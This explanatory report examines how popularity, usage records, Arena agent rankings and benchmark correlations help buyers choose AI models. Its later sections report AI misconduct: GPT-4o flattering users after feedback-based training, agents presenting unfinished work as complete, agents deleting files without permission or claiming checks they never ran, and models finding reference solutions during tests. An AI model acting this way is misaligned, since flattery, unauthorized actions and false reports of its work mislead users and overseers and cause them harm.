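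Popular songs became more popular, and unpopular ones less so, when visitors could see the counts. The most popular songs also differed from world to world. One song that came 26th among visitors who saw no counts came first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but most songs in between could end up almost anywhere. The gap between popular and unpopular songs and the differences between worlds were both larger when the site listed songs in order of popularity, as Hugging Face does when users sort models by downloads or open the trending list.

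Choosing a model differs from choosing a song because developers can test models on their own work, and a bad choice has more serious consequences. They also have a sensible reason to choose a popular model, since widely used models tend to get better software. Still, few developers test dozens of models, and the counts influence which ones they test. If two models are about equally good, an early lead could decide which one becomes the default.

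The GitHub data fit this explanation, since projects that gained more real stars tended to gain more in later months too. Unlike the Music Lab experiment, though, these data can't separate herding from quality, because a good project would keep attracting people even if nobody could see its stars.

### What a buyer can learn from the counts

Popularity does bring practical benefits. Volunteers and small companies adapt widely used models to run on cheaper hardware. Longpre and colleagues found that three groups that mainly do this accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. If the insurer picks a popular model, it will probably find a version that fits its servers, and someone else may already have reported and fixed the faults it runs into. With an obscure model, its own staff might have to adapt the model and fix the faults themselves.

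Recent activity is a better guide to whether a model will keep being supported than its lifetime download total. Meta's Llama models still had the second-highest total in March 2026, at 476 million downloads, according to Lambert and Brand. But their share of new derivatives had fallen from 44% in August 2024 to 11% in February 2026, and Meta had released few open models in the previous year. Derivative counts can also be inflated, as when spam caused a false jump in June 2024.

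Signs of real work are harder to fake than stars. In a study by He and colleagues, projects with suspected fake stars had few bug reports, proposed code changes or comments. The researchers also found 738 software packages linked to such projects. Half of these packages had at least 380 stars, but about 70% had no other packages depending on them. Before choosing a model, the insurer could check whether anyone answers recent months' bug reports for the software it plans to run the model with.

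## What usage records show: token share, retention and agent sessions

Download counts record only how often people fetch a model's files. Companies that run models for others can observe usage, including how much text customers send to each model, whether they return the following month and whether they accept the model's work.

### Counting tokens at OpenRouter

OpenRouter sells software developers access to hundreds of models from different makers through one account. It forwards each request to a company that runs the chosen model, and it publishes rankings of models by the number of tokens in the prompts and answers it handles. Most of these tokens cost money, so faking a high rank is much more expensive than on a download list.

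The totals reflect token volume more than the number of customers. If the insurer runs a million old claim files through model A at 20,000 tokens per file, it adds 20 billion tokens. If 10,000 small firms each use model B for 100 letters of 1,500 tokens, they add 1.5 billion. Model A then gets about 13 times as many tokens from one customer as model B gets from 10,000.

Free offers also distort the ranking. In the late summer of 2025, xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 rose to the top while several popular coding tools were offering it for free. Wordy models also gain, because a model that writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning before a 200-token letter adds 16 times as many output tokens as one that writes only the letter.

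OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who want to switch easily between models. Its usage data leave out companies that buy directly from a model maker or a cloud provider, people who use ChatGPT, and anyone who runs a model on their own servers. An insurer with strict rules on customer data would probably buy directly or run its own model, so OpenRouter's rankings contain little evidence about companies like it.

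In December 2025, OpenRouter and its investor Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, published *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), an analysis of more than 100 trillion tokens. It draws on records such as the model and token counts of each request, and on a small sample of prompts that a program sorted by subject. Programming grew from about 11% of tokens early in 2025 to more than half by the end of the year. Among open-weight models, about half of the tokens went to role-play, in which people chat or write stories with fictional characters. Neither programming nor role-play is close to the insurer's work.

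The average prompt also grew from roughly 1,500 tokens to over 6,000, so a model's token count could rise steeply without any new users.

Across models, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use. This comparison probably understates how much customers care about price, because better models tend to cost more.

### Who keeps using a model

The study's retention findings are more useful to a buyer, because a free trial can attract users more easily than it can keep them. Aubakirova and colleagues grouped users by the month in which they first used a model, then tracked what share of each group still used it in later months. Most groups shrank quickly. Two exceptions were the groups that started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in June. About 40% of each group were still using the model in the fifth month, equivalent to losing one in six remaining users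 every month.

The researchers call this the Glass Slipper effect, after Cinderella's shoe. In their account, some users have a job that no existing model does well enough. These users adopt the first model that does, build their software around it, and stay with it when newer models come out. Some users of DeepSeek's models left to try others and later came back, which the researchers also take as a sign of a good fit.

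The records show which users stayed with a model but not why. Replacing a model can mean rewriting and retesting the software around it, so some of these users may have stayed to avoid that work. Retention for that reason is not evidence that a new buyer should choose the model.

### Surveys of companies that buy AI

Surveys reach the large companies that OpenRouter mostly misses, but two surveys published within about two months of each other ranked different companies first. Menlo Ventures surveyed about 500 American decision-makers for *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025) and estimated that Anthropic received 40% of companies' spending on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 chief information officers at very large companies and reported in January 2026 that 78% of these companies used OpenAI's models in production and 44% used Anthropic's.

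Menlo has invested in Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz in OpenAI, so each firm's survey favoured a company it partly owns. This could happen without either firm making up data, since Menlo estimated shares of spending, while the 78% counts every company that uses OpenAI, however little it spends there. An investor may also find it easier to recruit respondents who already know the companies it backs. The insurer can use these surveys to learn which suppliers large companies have accepted, but a difference of ten or twenty points between suppliers is unreliable because it depends too much on who asked and what they asked.

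### When thumbs-up signals reward flattery

Companies that run chat products also collect feedback from their users, usually through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI learned how this feedback can mislead when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The version it finished releasing on 25 April 2025 flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even when they were angry or about to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

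OpenAI explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It trains models by rewarding answers according to several signals, and for this update it had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for flattery. It released the update because the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

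A click records how an answer seemed when the user read it. Suppose one of the insurer's claims handlers asks an assistant whether she was right to refuse a claim. She may well click thumbs-up when it agrees with her, then learn months later, after the customer appeals, that she and the assistant were both wrong. A trial lasting a few days would count that answer as a success.

### How Agent Arena scores a session

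In June 2026, Arena introduced Agent Arena, a ranking that depends less on momentary opinion. It compares how well models work as agents, which carry out a job in many steps using tools such as web search. A visitor gives one agent a job, and Arena measures how the session goes instead of asking for a vote between two answers. In one week, Arena recorded 160,480 tasks in 128,244 sessions, with an average of 16.5 tool calls per session. Writing code was the largest category, at 17.5% of tasks. Research made up 10.8% and creating documents 9.1%.

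The ranking began with five signals. One involves Bash, a text interface that an agent uses to run commands on a computer.

| Original signal | What counted in a model's favour in June | What had changed by late November |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed Success | The user's last click on the task was "approve" | Renamed Task Completion |
| Praise vs. Complaint | The user's messages contained more explicit praise than complaint | Nothing |
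| Steerability | The user accepted the agent's fix after correcting it | Redefined on 30 September |
| Bash Recovery | The agent needed few further commands to recover from an error | Redefined and renamed Bash Reliability on 12 October |
| Tool Hallucination | The agent never called a tool that does not exist | Retired on 18 November |

Arena assigns the model for each session at random. On OpenRouter, by contrast, customers choose, and a company may send its hardest jobs to the most expensive model, which then fails more often than a cheap model doing easy ones. With random assignment, every model gets the same mix of users and jobs on average, so differences in the results must come from the models or from chance. Arena calls a model's effect its net improvement:

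net improvement = average result of the sessions given this model − average result of all sessions, if every model had an equal share

In practice, some models get more sessions than others. Arena corrects for this by weighting each session:

weight = chance of drawing this model under equal shares / chance of drawing it in practice

Suppose there are three models and 1,000 sessions, and Arena gives half of the sessions to model A.

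| Model | Sessions | Weight of each session | Tasks approved | Net improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 0.67 | 70% | +10 points |
| B | 250 | 1.33 | 60% | 0 |
| C | 250 | 1.33 | 50% | −10 points |

The unweighted average is 62.5%, because the best model had the most sessions. After weighting, each model counts as 333 sessions and the average is 60%, so A is 10 points above it. With this many sessions, A's 95% confidence interval is about ±4 points. Arena also gives recent sessions extra weight, so that the ranking follows changes in the models and their users.

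Arena repeats the calculation for each signal and averages the results. In the first ranking, GPT-5.5 at its high setting led with +10.7%, and Grok 4.3 came last with −25.1%. These percentages are hard to interpret because they combine users' approval with how neatly an agent handles a command line, so a model could improve its score without finishing more jobs.

A model's net improvement also depends on the other models in the ranking. If a model D with 80% approval joined the example, the average would rise to 65% and A's lead over it would shrink to 5 points, even though A worked as well as before. Something like this probably happened to GPT-5.5, whose score at the same setting had fallen to +7.73% by 13 August, when Arena (2026) ranked 49 models using 1.79 million sessions. The newer Claude Opus 5 had +12.19%.

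### Why Arena redefined two signals

Random assignment makes a comparison fair only if Arena counts every session or leaves some out for reasons unrelated to the model. The original Steerability score covered only sessions in which a user had corrected the agent, and whether a user did so depended largely on the agent's own mistakes.

Two hypothetical agents each take 100 turns. Agent A makes 20 mistakes and fixes 16 of them when users complain. Agent B makes four and fixes three. A's original Steerability score would be 80% and B's 75%, although A left four mistakes unfixed and B left one. Arena gave essentially this reason for changing the score on 30 September. The new version covers every turn that Arena can judge, so an agent gets credit for being right the first time, and it counts repeated corrections more heavily than a single one. This helps the newest leading models, which need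 fewer corrections.

Bash Recovery had the same fault, since it excluded sessions without errors. It also counted any successful command after an error as a recovery, even if the two were unrelated. The new score is the number of failures per command.

Arena also changed how it detects failures. Its old rules sometimes flagged a search that correctly found nothing as a failure, and they missed errors hidden inside a chain of commands. A language model now evaluates each command by its purpose, its result and the cause of any error. It can distinguish an agent's typing mistake from a broken server, which a simple rule often can't.

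The judge may introduce its own errors. Arena reported in September that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. That bias should matter less in deciding whether a command failed than in picking the better of two letters, but it could still favour some companies' models. Many models moved when the new score was introduced, but the judge and the formula changed on the same day, so readers can't easily tell which change was responsible.

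Readers also have to keep track of changing definitions. Arena's help page still describes Steerability as how often a model makes a satisfactory fix when users correct it, next to names Arena introduced in November.

### What changed in November

On 18 November, Arena replaced the overall ranking with the Agent Arena Index, based on more than 10.9 million sessions, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces Arena's changelog. Arena dropped one of its five signals, Tool Hallucination, because leading models now rarely call tools that don't exist. It also added six narrower indexes, including ones for coding and office work.

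Arena now anchors scores to a set of established models, which is the most useful change for anyone following a model over time. In the earlier example, adding model D would no longer halve A's lead. The new scores run from roughly 1,000 to 1,500 and look like those in Arena's text ranking, but they come from session outcomes instead of battles, so the conversion from score gaps to win rates does not apply to them.

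Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) shows how much a combined score can hide. These are four of its 69 models on 22 November:

| Model | Coding Index | Task Completion score | Median cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1,487 | 1,338 | $33.11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) | 1,380 | 1,334 | $8.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Max) | 1,329 | 1,346 | $8.38 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1,291 | 1,293 | $2.17 |

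Claude Fable 5.2 leads the index by 107 points, yet Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores slightly higher on Task Completion at a quarter of the cost. Fable's lead must come from the index's other signals, meaning more praise, fewer corrections or more reliable commands. A company whose programmers work alongside the agent all day might pay for those, but a company that only wants finished jobs has much less reason to.

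Cost is a good reason to look at usage records, since a price list doesn't show what a model costs in practice. Arena found that some models with low prices per token were expensive to use because they took more steps or because users needed more turns to get what they wanted.

### When nobody confirms the result

Task Completion is the signal closest to what a buyer wants to know, but Arena records it only when a user clicks a button. The tasks without a click may not be a random sample.

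Suppose two agents each get 1,000 jobs. A does 800 of them properly and B does 700. Half of the users with a good result click "approve". When A fails, half of the affected users notice and click "disapprove". B's failures are harder to spot, so only a fifth of the affected users notice and click "disapprove". A then has 400 approvals and 100 disapprovals, an approval rate of 80%. B has 350 approvals and 60 disapprovals, a rate of 85%. B ranks higher even though it fails more often, because users notice a smaller share of its failures.

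Agents sometimes present unfinished work as complete. In June, Arena examined requests with several parts and found that agents covered every part in 58% of cases, left a part incomplete in 34%, and dropped a part without saying so in the other 8%. If an agent summarises an insurance policy for a claims handler and leaves out an exclusion, she may not find out unless she reads the policy herself.

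### The Alignment Index

In October 2026, Arena introduced a separate ranking for failures of this kind. The Alignment Index compared 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions and counted three failures:

- **Unauthorized action.** The agent does something the user has not approved. For example, a user asks whether a newsletter is scheduled yet, and the agent schedules it.
- **Deceptive completion.** The agent presents work as finished when it isn't. For example, a user asks for slides covering everything in some notes, and the agent hands over slides that cover seven of the eight points.
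- **False attribution to the user.** The agent claims that the user made a choice they never made. For example, it offers options A and B, the user replies "Continue", and the agent starts on A "since you chose A".

GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the best models, and newer generations generally did better than older ones. Arena still found serious failures among the leading models. Some agents deleted files without permission, and some claimed to have run checks they had not run.

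The first version relied on users to object, so it had the same weakness as Task Completion. On 17 November, Arena switched to AI judges, which read each sampled session in full, including the agent's tool calls and their results. The judges come from several companies and work independently, and Arena counts a failure only when a majority agree. If three judges each got 10% of sessions wrong and their mistakes were unrelated, the majority would be wrong in 2.8%. The real improvement is probably smaller, because models trained on similar text tend to get the same sessions wrong.

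Arena also wrote stricter rules for ambiguous cases. According to Releasebot, the changes raised most models' failure rates but left their ranking much the same. A buyer who compared a model's October rate with its late-November rate might wrongly conclude that the model had become less trustworthy.

Some of the rules are debatable. An agent that covers seven of eight points may have overlooked the eighth, while "deceptive" suggests an intention that a judge cannot establish from a transcript. The insurer needn't settle this, since a missing exclusion does the same damage whether or not it was deliberate. But it shouldn't treat a high rate of deceptive completion as proof that a model intends to mislead people.

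Longer sessions also give an agent more chances to fail. If an agent had a 0.5% chance of failing at each tool call, a session of 16.5 calls would contain at least one failure about 8% of the time, and a session of 100 calls 39% of the time. The 0.5% rate is invented, but the calculation shows why a company that plans to leave agents working for hours shouldn't rely on an average from much shorter sessions.

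### What random assignment leaves open

Random assignment makes the comparison between models fair for the people who use Agent Mode, but those people choose to use it, and they bring tasks they are willing to give to a public website. That should rule out the insurer's claim files. In the June data, coding and debugging made up about a quarter of tasks. The mix may have shifted since 27 October, when Arena began letting users connect accounts such as Gmail and Google Drive. This change probably brings in more office work, but it also makes earlier and later scores harder to compare.

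The agents also run inside Arena's own harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Arena plans to randomise parts of the harness, but its published method so far varies only the main model. In a separate test of 21 combinations of models and harnesses for coding, Arena found that the harness could change the cost considerably even when success rates were similar. The insurer would run a model in different software, so its costs could differ a good deal from Arena's.

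Arena decides what counts as success, how much weight each signal gets and when to change the rules. It has been fairly open about this, explaining its reasons for both redefinitions and promising to publish older scores recalculated under the new rules, which would let readers separate a change in a model from a change in the measurement. Still, four of the five original signals were redefined, renamed or retired within six months. The insurer would do better to follow the one or two signals closest to its own work, and to check the changelog before interpreting a model's rise or fall.

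## What rankings and popularity predict

If the insurer buys the model at the top of Arena's text ranking, it is assuming that the votes also predict how well the model handles difficult calculations, the insurer's own software and, eventually, real claims. Researchers have most often compared arena rankings with automated benchmarks.

### Agreement with automated benchmarks

Most of these comparisons use a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings put the models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Some use a related measure, Kendall's tau, which is easier to interpret because it converts directly into a share of pairs:

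share of pairs in the same order = (1 + tau) / 2

Two unrelated rankings agree on about half of all pairs.

Benchmarks agree fairly well. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between them, with 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Those figures don't include arena votes. Epoch AI also leaves rankings like WebDev Arena out of its combined index, because the index only accepts scores between 0 and 1. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a rival index that combines nine tests, several of them on programming or command-line work, so a model could do well on it and still write letters that people dislike.

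Direct comparisons with Arena give mixed results. *DR-Arena* (2026) tested models that do research on the web, and *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) tested longer conversations in European languages. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) had AI judges compare each model with one fixed opponent. Kargi and Salinas had AI judges decide real Arena battles.

| Study | Date | What it compared with Arena | Pairs in the same order |
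|---|---|---|---|
| *DR-Arena* | January 2026 | Web research by 6 models | 93% |
| *Mediocrity is the key* | March 2026 | AI judges' rankings, averaged over different fixed opponents | 74% |
| Kargi and Salinas | June 2026 | Eight AI judges' rankings of 55 models | Roughly 84–93% |
| *Language Equality has a Price* | August 2026 | Conversations with 5 models | 80% |

The smallest studies are the hardest to interpret. DR-Arena's rank correlation of 0.94 is based on only six models, and it means that two neighbours swapped places. Two older benchmarks for web research had negative correlations with Arena's search ranking. In the European study, Arena's order matched 8 of 10 pairs, compared with 7 for a test of science questions, 6 for a harder academic test and 5 for a test of web browsing. Arena's lead was only one pair, and a random order would match at least 8 pairs about 12% of the time.

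*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites advice to use at least ten models when comparing model rankings. It estimates that even with fifteen models, the standard error of a rank correlation is about 0.27 when the true correlation is near zero. The same calculation gives 0.5 for five models.

Before 2025, benchmark makers often advertised how closely their benchmarks reproduced Arena's ranking; ArenaHard's figure was 98.6%. But ArenaHard's results depend heavily on which AI model acts as judge. Kargi and Salinas note that on its leaderboard in May 2026, changing the judge cut one Gemini 2.5 model's win rate from 79% to 49% and moved it from second place to eighth. *LiveBench* (2024), a benchmark whose questions have definite answers, found overall trends similar to Arena's, but some models did noticeably better on one than on the other.

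Rankings can agree even when the judgments behind them often differ. When a judge and a human voter both chose a winner in Kargi and Salinas's data, they chose the same one only 72–78% of the time. Many of these disagreements cancel out over hundreds of battles, but not for a customer who receives only one letter.

### Why a correlation above 0.9 says little about the top ten

Most published correlations cover models of very different strength. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart will rank similarly on almost any benchmark, which raises the correlation. The formula for a rank correlation shows how little the order at the top then matters:

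rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose an arena and an automated index each rank 100 models. The two rankings match from 11th place down, but the index reverses the top ten. The arena's first model is tenth on the index, a difference of nine places, its second is ninth, a difference of seven, and so on. The squared differences add up to 330, so the Spearman correlation is 1 − 1,980/999,900, or 0.998.

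| How the index orders the 100 models | Rank correlation with the arena |
|---|---|
| Top ten in random order, the rest the same | About 0.999 |
| Top ten reversed, the rest the same | 0.998 |
| Every group of ten reversed | 0.980 |

An index could get the order backwards within every group of ten and still advertise a correlation of 0.98.

Of course, no real index fails this neatly. A more realistic one predicts each model's arena score with some random error, and its correlation depends on how large that error is compared with the spread of the scores:

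correlation = spread / √(spread² + error²)

If the 100 scores have a standard deviation of 100 points and the index has a typical error of 46, the correlation across all the models is 0.91. The top ten in Arena's November text ranking span only 26 points, with a standard deviation of about 8 if they are evenly spaced. With the same error, the correlation among those ten falls to 0.17, and the index would put the first and tenth models in the right order only about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

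A study of real models found the same pattern. Ramaswamy, Demeure and Rrapaj (2025), in *Model Consistency as a Cheap yet Predictive Proxy for LLM Elo Scores*, had 24 models act as judges and measured how consistently each judge picked the same winner when repeatedly comparing the same two other models. This consistency had a correlation of 0.91 with the judges' own Arena scores, which ranged from 1,008 to 1,315, but only 0.12 within the strongest group of models. The groups were small, so the 0.12 is imprecise, but Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded that their measure can't separate the best models.

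The insurer can therefore use either kind of ranking to rule out weak models. If an arena and an index rank two leading models in opposite orders, that is normal and doesn't show that either ranking is faulty.

### When models have to operate a computer

Much office work involves more than writing text. For example, an agent that handles claims might have to open a file, copy a figure into a form and save the result. In *Computer Agent Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether people's preferences about such work match benchmark results.

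A user sets up a virtual computer, for example by uploading a file or opening a website, and describes a task. Two anonymous agents then carry it out on identical machines. The user watches recordings of both, chooses the better one and says whether each did the task correctly. After filtering, the study had 2,201 votes on 12 agents. The votes came from 1,058 people, most of them paid participants.

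| Rank | Model | Score | Tasks judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,167 | 52.0% |
| 2 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,140 | 52.3% |
| 3 | UI-TARS-1.5 | 1,092 | 49.9% |
| 4 | Operator | 1,064 | 37.4% |
| 8 | GPT-5 | 1,002 | 34.3% |
| 12 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 829 | 11.8% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro led Arena's text ranking for much of 2025 but came last here, so text rank would have been a very poor guide for an insurer choosing an agent. It trails Claude Sonnet 4 by 338 points, which means Claude Sonnet 4 should win about 87% of battles between them.

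The software around the models may explain part of this gap. Wang and colleagues ran some models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Operator, in their makers' frameworks for computer use, and used a standard framework for models that had none. GPT-5's rank is also uncertain because it had only 108 votes, which left a margin of roughly ±67 points.

The study reports "striking ranking reversals" against existing benchmarks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat UI-TARS-1.5 and Operator in the arena but ranked below both on two tests of web browsing, WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web. "Striking" may be too strong for OSWorld, a test of general computer use. Wang and colleagues compared five models on it, and only the order of the middle three differed from the arena, with Claude Sonnet 4 first and Claude 3.5 Sonnet last in both rankings.

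The choice of tasks explains some of the differences. Wang and colleagues split 1,000 of their users' tasks by whether they resembled those in OSWorld. Claude 3.7 Sonnet led in both groups, but UI-TARS-1.5 did better on the tasks that resembled the benchmark. Its OSWorld score would therefore have been a poor guide for a buyer with other kinds of work.

People's votes closely followed their own judgments of correctness. The rankings of the 12 agents by votes and by judged correctness have a correlation of about 0.96. This is encouraging, but the same people made both judgments, and someone who likes how an agent works may also be quicker to call its result correct.

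### Quality, price and usage

If buyers chose models mainly for quality, usage would be a good substitute for testing. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues compared usage with quality in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), using data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud service. They measured quality with Artificial Analysis's index, not Arena scores.

Most usage went to models that scored well below the best. In December 2025, about 90% of OpenRouter's tokens went to models that scored roughly 0.6 or less on the index, while the top model scored over 0.7. Customers also used higher-scoring models for some tasks than for others. The average score, weighted by tokens, was 0.51 for programming and 0.32 for translation. Customers paid an average of $0.17 per million prompt tokens for translation, compared with $1.40 for search engine optimisation. A translation model may be popular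 because it is cheap and good enough. That is useful to know if the insurer needs translations, but it is weak evidence of how well the model reads policies.

Published estimates link price to usage more strongly among companies offering the same model than across different models. OpenRouter's *State of AI* reports that, across models, a lower price went with hardly any extra use. Demirer and colleagues compared companies that offer the same model, and in their preliminary estimates a 10% lower price went with slightly more than 10% extra use. Customers can change supplier and keep the same model, but changing to a cheaper model may also change the answers they get.

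Contracts and defaults also affect the counts. Azure did not sell Anthropic's models during the period Demirer and colleagues studied. If the insurer had bought its AI through an existing Microsoft contract, its usage would have shown no demand for Claude, even if its staff would have preferred Claude's letters.

Habit also affects which models companies use. Over half of the companies in the Azure data used a single model in any given month, and most of those that used several still put more than 90% of their usage into one. Demirer and colleagues interpret this as companies trying other models without relying on them. When Anthropic released a new Sonnet model, most of its users came from older Sonnet models. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* reports more generally that a new model rarely draws its demand from rival makers' customers. A new model's early growth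 is therefore weak evidence that it beats a rival's model.

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found an even larger gap between usage and measured value. Between May and September 2025, closed (proprietary) models processed about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens at around six times the price of open ones. Many customers paid more for a closed model when an open one scored higher on benchmarks. Nagle and Yue estimate that switching to the open model in such cases would save customers $24.8 billion a year across the whole market.

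That estimate extrapolates from a platform with under 1% of the market and counts only price and benchmark scores. Nagle and Yue suggest that switching costs, trust in a brand and reluctance to use foreign models may explain the customers' choices, but they acknowledge that their data can't separate these reasons. Customers may also have noticed faults that the benchmarks missed, in which case the real savings would be smaller than estimated.

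They report that open models reached about 97% of closed models' performance on Arena, which is misleading because only differences between Arena scores have meaning. Scores of 1,459 and 1,500 have a ratio of 97%, but Arena adds 1,000 points to every score. Without those points, the scores would be 459 and 500, a ratio of 92%. The gap is 41 points either way, so the closed model should win about 56% of battles.

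The market has since changed, and open models now process 69.1% of the OpenRouter tokens that can be classed as open or closed, according to the investor Tunguz in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*. Their share of spending must be smaller. If closed models still cost six times as much, they would account for about 73% of spending with 31% of the tokens. A buyer who reads that open models are "winning" should check whether the claim is about tokens or money.

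### Results inside a company

The insurer would most like to know whether a higher-ranked model resolves more customer requests or makes fewer errors. None of these studies measured that, so they provide no evidence that buying a higher-ranked model improves a company's results.

*RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026) comes closest, though it tested the models' forecasts and not their own work. The researchers gave 12 models descriptions of 33 real changes at organisations, such as government contact centres and software teams that had adopted AI tools. The descriptions hid the organisations' identities and included only what was known before each change. Each model predicted the effect, for example on waiting times, and the researchers scored the predictions against what happened.

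| Ranking | Pairs of models in the same order as on the real changes |
|---|---|
| RehearsalBench's own simulated contact centres | 89% |
| Price per output token | 67% |
| Arena's text ranking, 27 October 2026 | 60% |

Arena's figure covers 55 pairs among 11 models, and a random order would do at least that well about one time in five. The comparison is also a weak test of Arena, because Siddiqui and Perera added it after seeing their results, and the models differed only modestly in how well they predicted the real changes. Siddiqui works for Afterflow, the company behind RehearsalBench, so the 89% needs independent confirmation. Still, the result gives the insurer no reason to pick Arena's top model to advise it on reorganising its call centre.

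Better evidence is hard to get because a company usually sees only the results of the choice it made. Siddiqui and Perera give the example of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which decided in July 2025 to replace 45 customer-service jobs with an AI voice bot. Its staff union soon reported that call volumes were rising, and a month later the bank dropped the plan and admitted that it still needed those jobs. The bank learned about one bot in one call centre, but not whether a higher-ranked model would have coped with the calls.

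## How a buyer can combine the signals for one use

A company can learn more than the bank did by comparing several models on its own past work before choosing one. A law firm, for example, might want a model to summarise contracts so that its lawyers can quickly see how long a client is bound, what it costs to leave early and who pays if something goes wrong. Its choice is easier than the insurer's in one way, because anyone with the contract can check most of a summary. But lawyers' time is expensive, so the firm should rule out as many models as it can before asking anyone to vote.

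### Requirements that no ranking covers

Failing some requirements rules out a model, however good its summaries are. The contracts are confidential, so the supplier must agree not to train on them, and the firm has to know where the supplier stores them and for how long. Some clients may forbid the firm to send them to any outside company. The model must also handle the languages the firm works in and accept its longest contracts in full. Speed matters if a lawyer will be waiting for the summary during a call, but not if the firm runs its summaries overnight.

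The firm needs a small trial to find out what a model costs, because the price per token is a poor guide. On 8 July 2026, the software company Databricks published a test of coding models on its own past work (*Databricks’ Internal Coding Benchmark*, 2026). Gaba, Mathur and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Coding Agents on Databricks’ Multi-Million Line Codebase*, found that Claude Opus 4.8 cost about 1.7 times as much per token as Claude Sonnet 5, but Sonnet 5 used 1.9 times as many tokens. Sonnet 5 therefore cost more per task ($2.09 against $1.94), and it completed fewer tasks (81% against 87%).

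The law firm could run twenty contracts through each candidate and look at the bill. The model will probably cost less than the lawyer's time spent checking its summaries. If a lawyer costs $200 an hour and takes 15 minutes to check a summary, each check costs $50. A model whose summaries took two minutes less to check would save almost $7 per contract.

### Drawing up a shortlist

The firm can then look for the public ranking closest to its work. Arena has a legal and government board, although people without legal training probably write most of its prompts. Arena also launched a document ranking in March 2026. Users upload PDFs and ask models to summarise them or answer questions about them, according to Arena's *March 2026* (2026). This task is closer to the firm's, but the documents can be about anything.

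A cautious rule is to keep every model whose confidence interval overlaps the leader's. On 23 December 2025, the leader of Arena's legal board scored 1,513 ± 34, so its interval went down to 1,479. Twelve other models could plausibly score that high, and these four rows show how the rule works:

| Place | Maker | Score | Votes | Top of the interval | Keep? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google | 1,513 ± 34 | 326 | 1,547 | Yes |
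| 8 | Google | 1,472 ± 9 | 5,307 | 1,481 | Yes |
| 11 | Anthropic | 1,462 ± 12 | 2,927 | 1,474 | No |
| 20 | Baidu | 1,456 ± 38 | 244 | 1,494 | Yes |

The rule drops the model in 11th place but keeps the Baidu model in 20th, which has so few votes that it could be much better than its score. This is reasonable for a shortlist, since the firm can identify a weak model at little cost in the next step. If thirteen models are too many, the firm can keep only the ten whose published rank spread includes first place. The other three have intervals that overlap the leader's but lie wholly below those of the models in third and fourth place.

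A buyer has to apply the hard requirements first, because they can change the list completely. Only one of the thirteen models, from DeepSeek, had open weights. A firm whose clients forbid outside processing would have to apply the rule again, starting from that model, which would give it 17 open-weight candidates. The leading models have changed since December, so a firm choosing today would need the current board.

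### What a program can check

Databricks' account is a useful guide to the next step, although the company was testing programmers' tools and used software tests instead of votes. Databricks built its tasks from its engineers' recent code changes, leaving out any made by AI. It rewrote the description of each change to remove hints about the solution, and people checked every task.

The law firm could do the same with recent contracts that its lawyers summarised without AI. For each one, two lawyers would agree on a key of about 20 terms, such as the renewal date, the notice period, the cap on liability and any exclusions. The model would write its summary and also fill in a table of terms, with a clause number and a short exact quotation for each. A program can then calculate two error rates:

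missed = terms in the key that the table lacks / terms in the key

invented = terms in the table that the contract lacks / terms in the table

If the key has 20 terms and a model lists 18, of which 17 are right and one is invented, the model has missed 15% of the terms in the key and invented 6% of those it listed. The program can compare dates and amounts with the key and search the contract for each quotation. It can't detect a genuine quotation that the model has misinterpreted or a written summary that contradicts the table, so lawyers still have to read some of the summaries.

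Databricks made two mistakes that a law firm could repeat. One of its tests required exact wording, so it failed models that phrased the answer differently. A contract test should accept both "90 days" and "ninety days", though perhaps not "three months", which can be 92 days. Some models also scored suspiciously well because they could find the engineers' original solution in the project's history. A model with access to the law firm's document system might find the lawyers' finished summary, so the firm should block that access during the test.

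Databricks did not use an AI model to judge correctness, because it had found that doing so "rewards sounding right over being right." The law firm could use an AI judge to flag possible omissions for a lawyer to check, but shouldn't use it to decide which model passes.

The results will probably sort the models into groups more reliably than they rank them. Databricks found three groups and paid little attention to differences of a couple of points. The open-weight GLM 5.2 was in the top group, statistically tied with Opus 4.8, and cost $1.28 per task. Databricks sells software for switching between models, so it benefits from concluding that companies need a mix of them. But a law firm that repeats the exercise on its own contracts doesn't have to rely on that conclusion.

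### Where popularity helps

Adoption signals can help the firm choose between models that have passed these tests, but only on practical questions. A model's share of tokens on OpenRouter, for example, is no evidence that it will find an exclusion clause. For open-weight models, recent activity is a better guide to future support than total downloads. For a proprietary model, the firm should ask whether its document system already connects to the model and how much notice the supplier gives before withdrawing a version.

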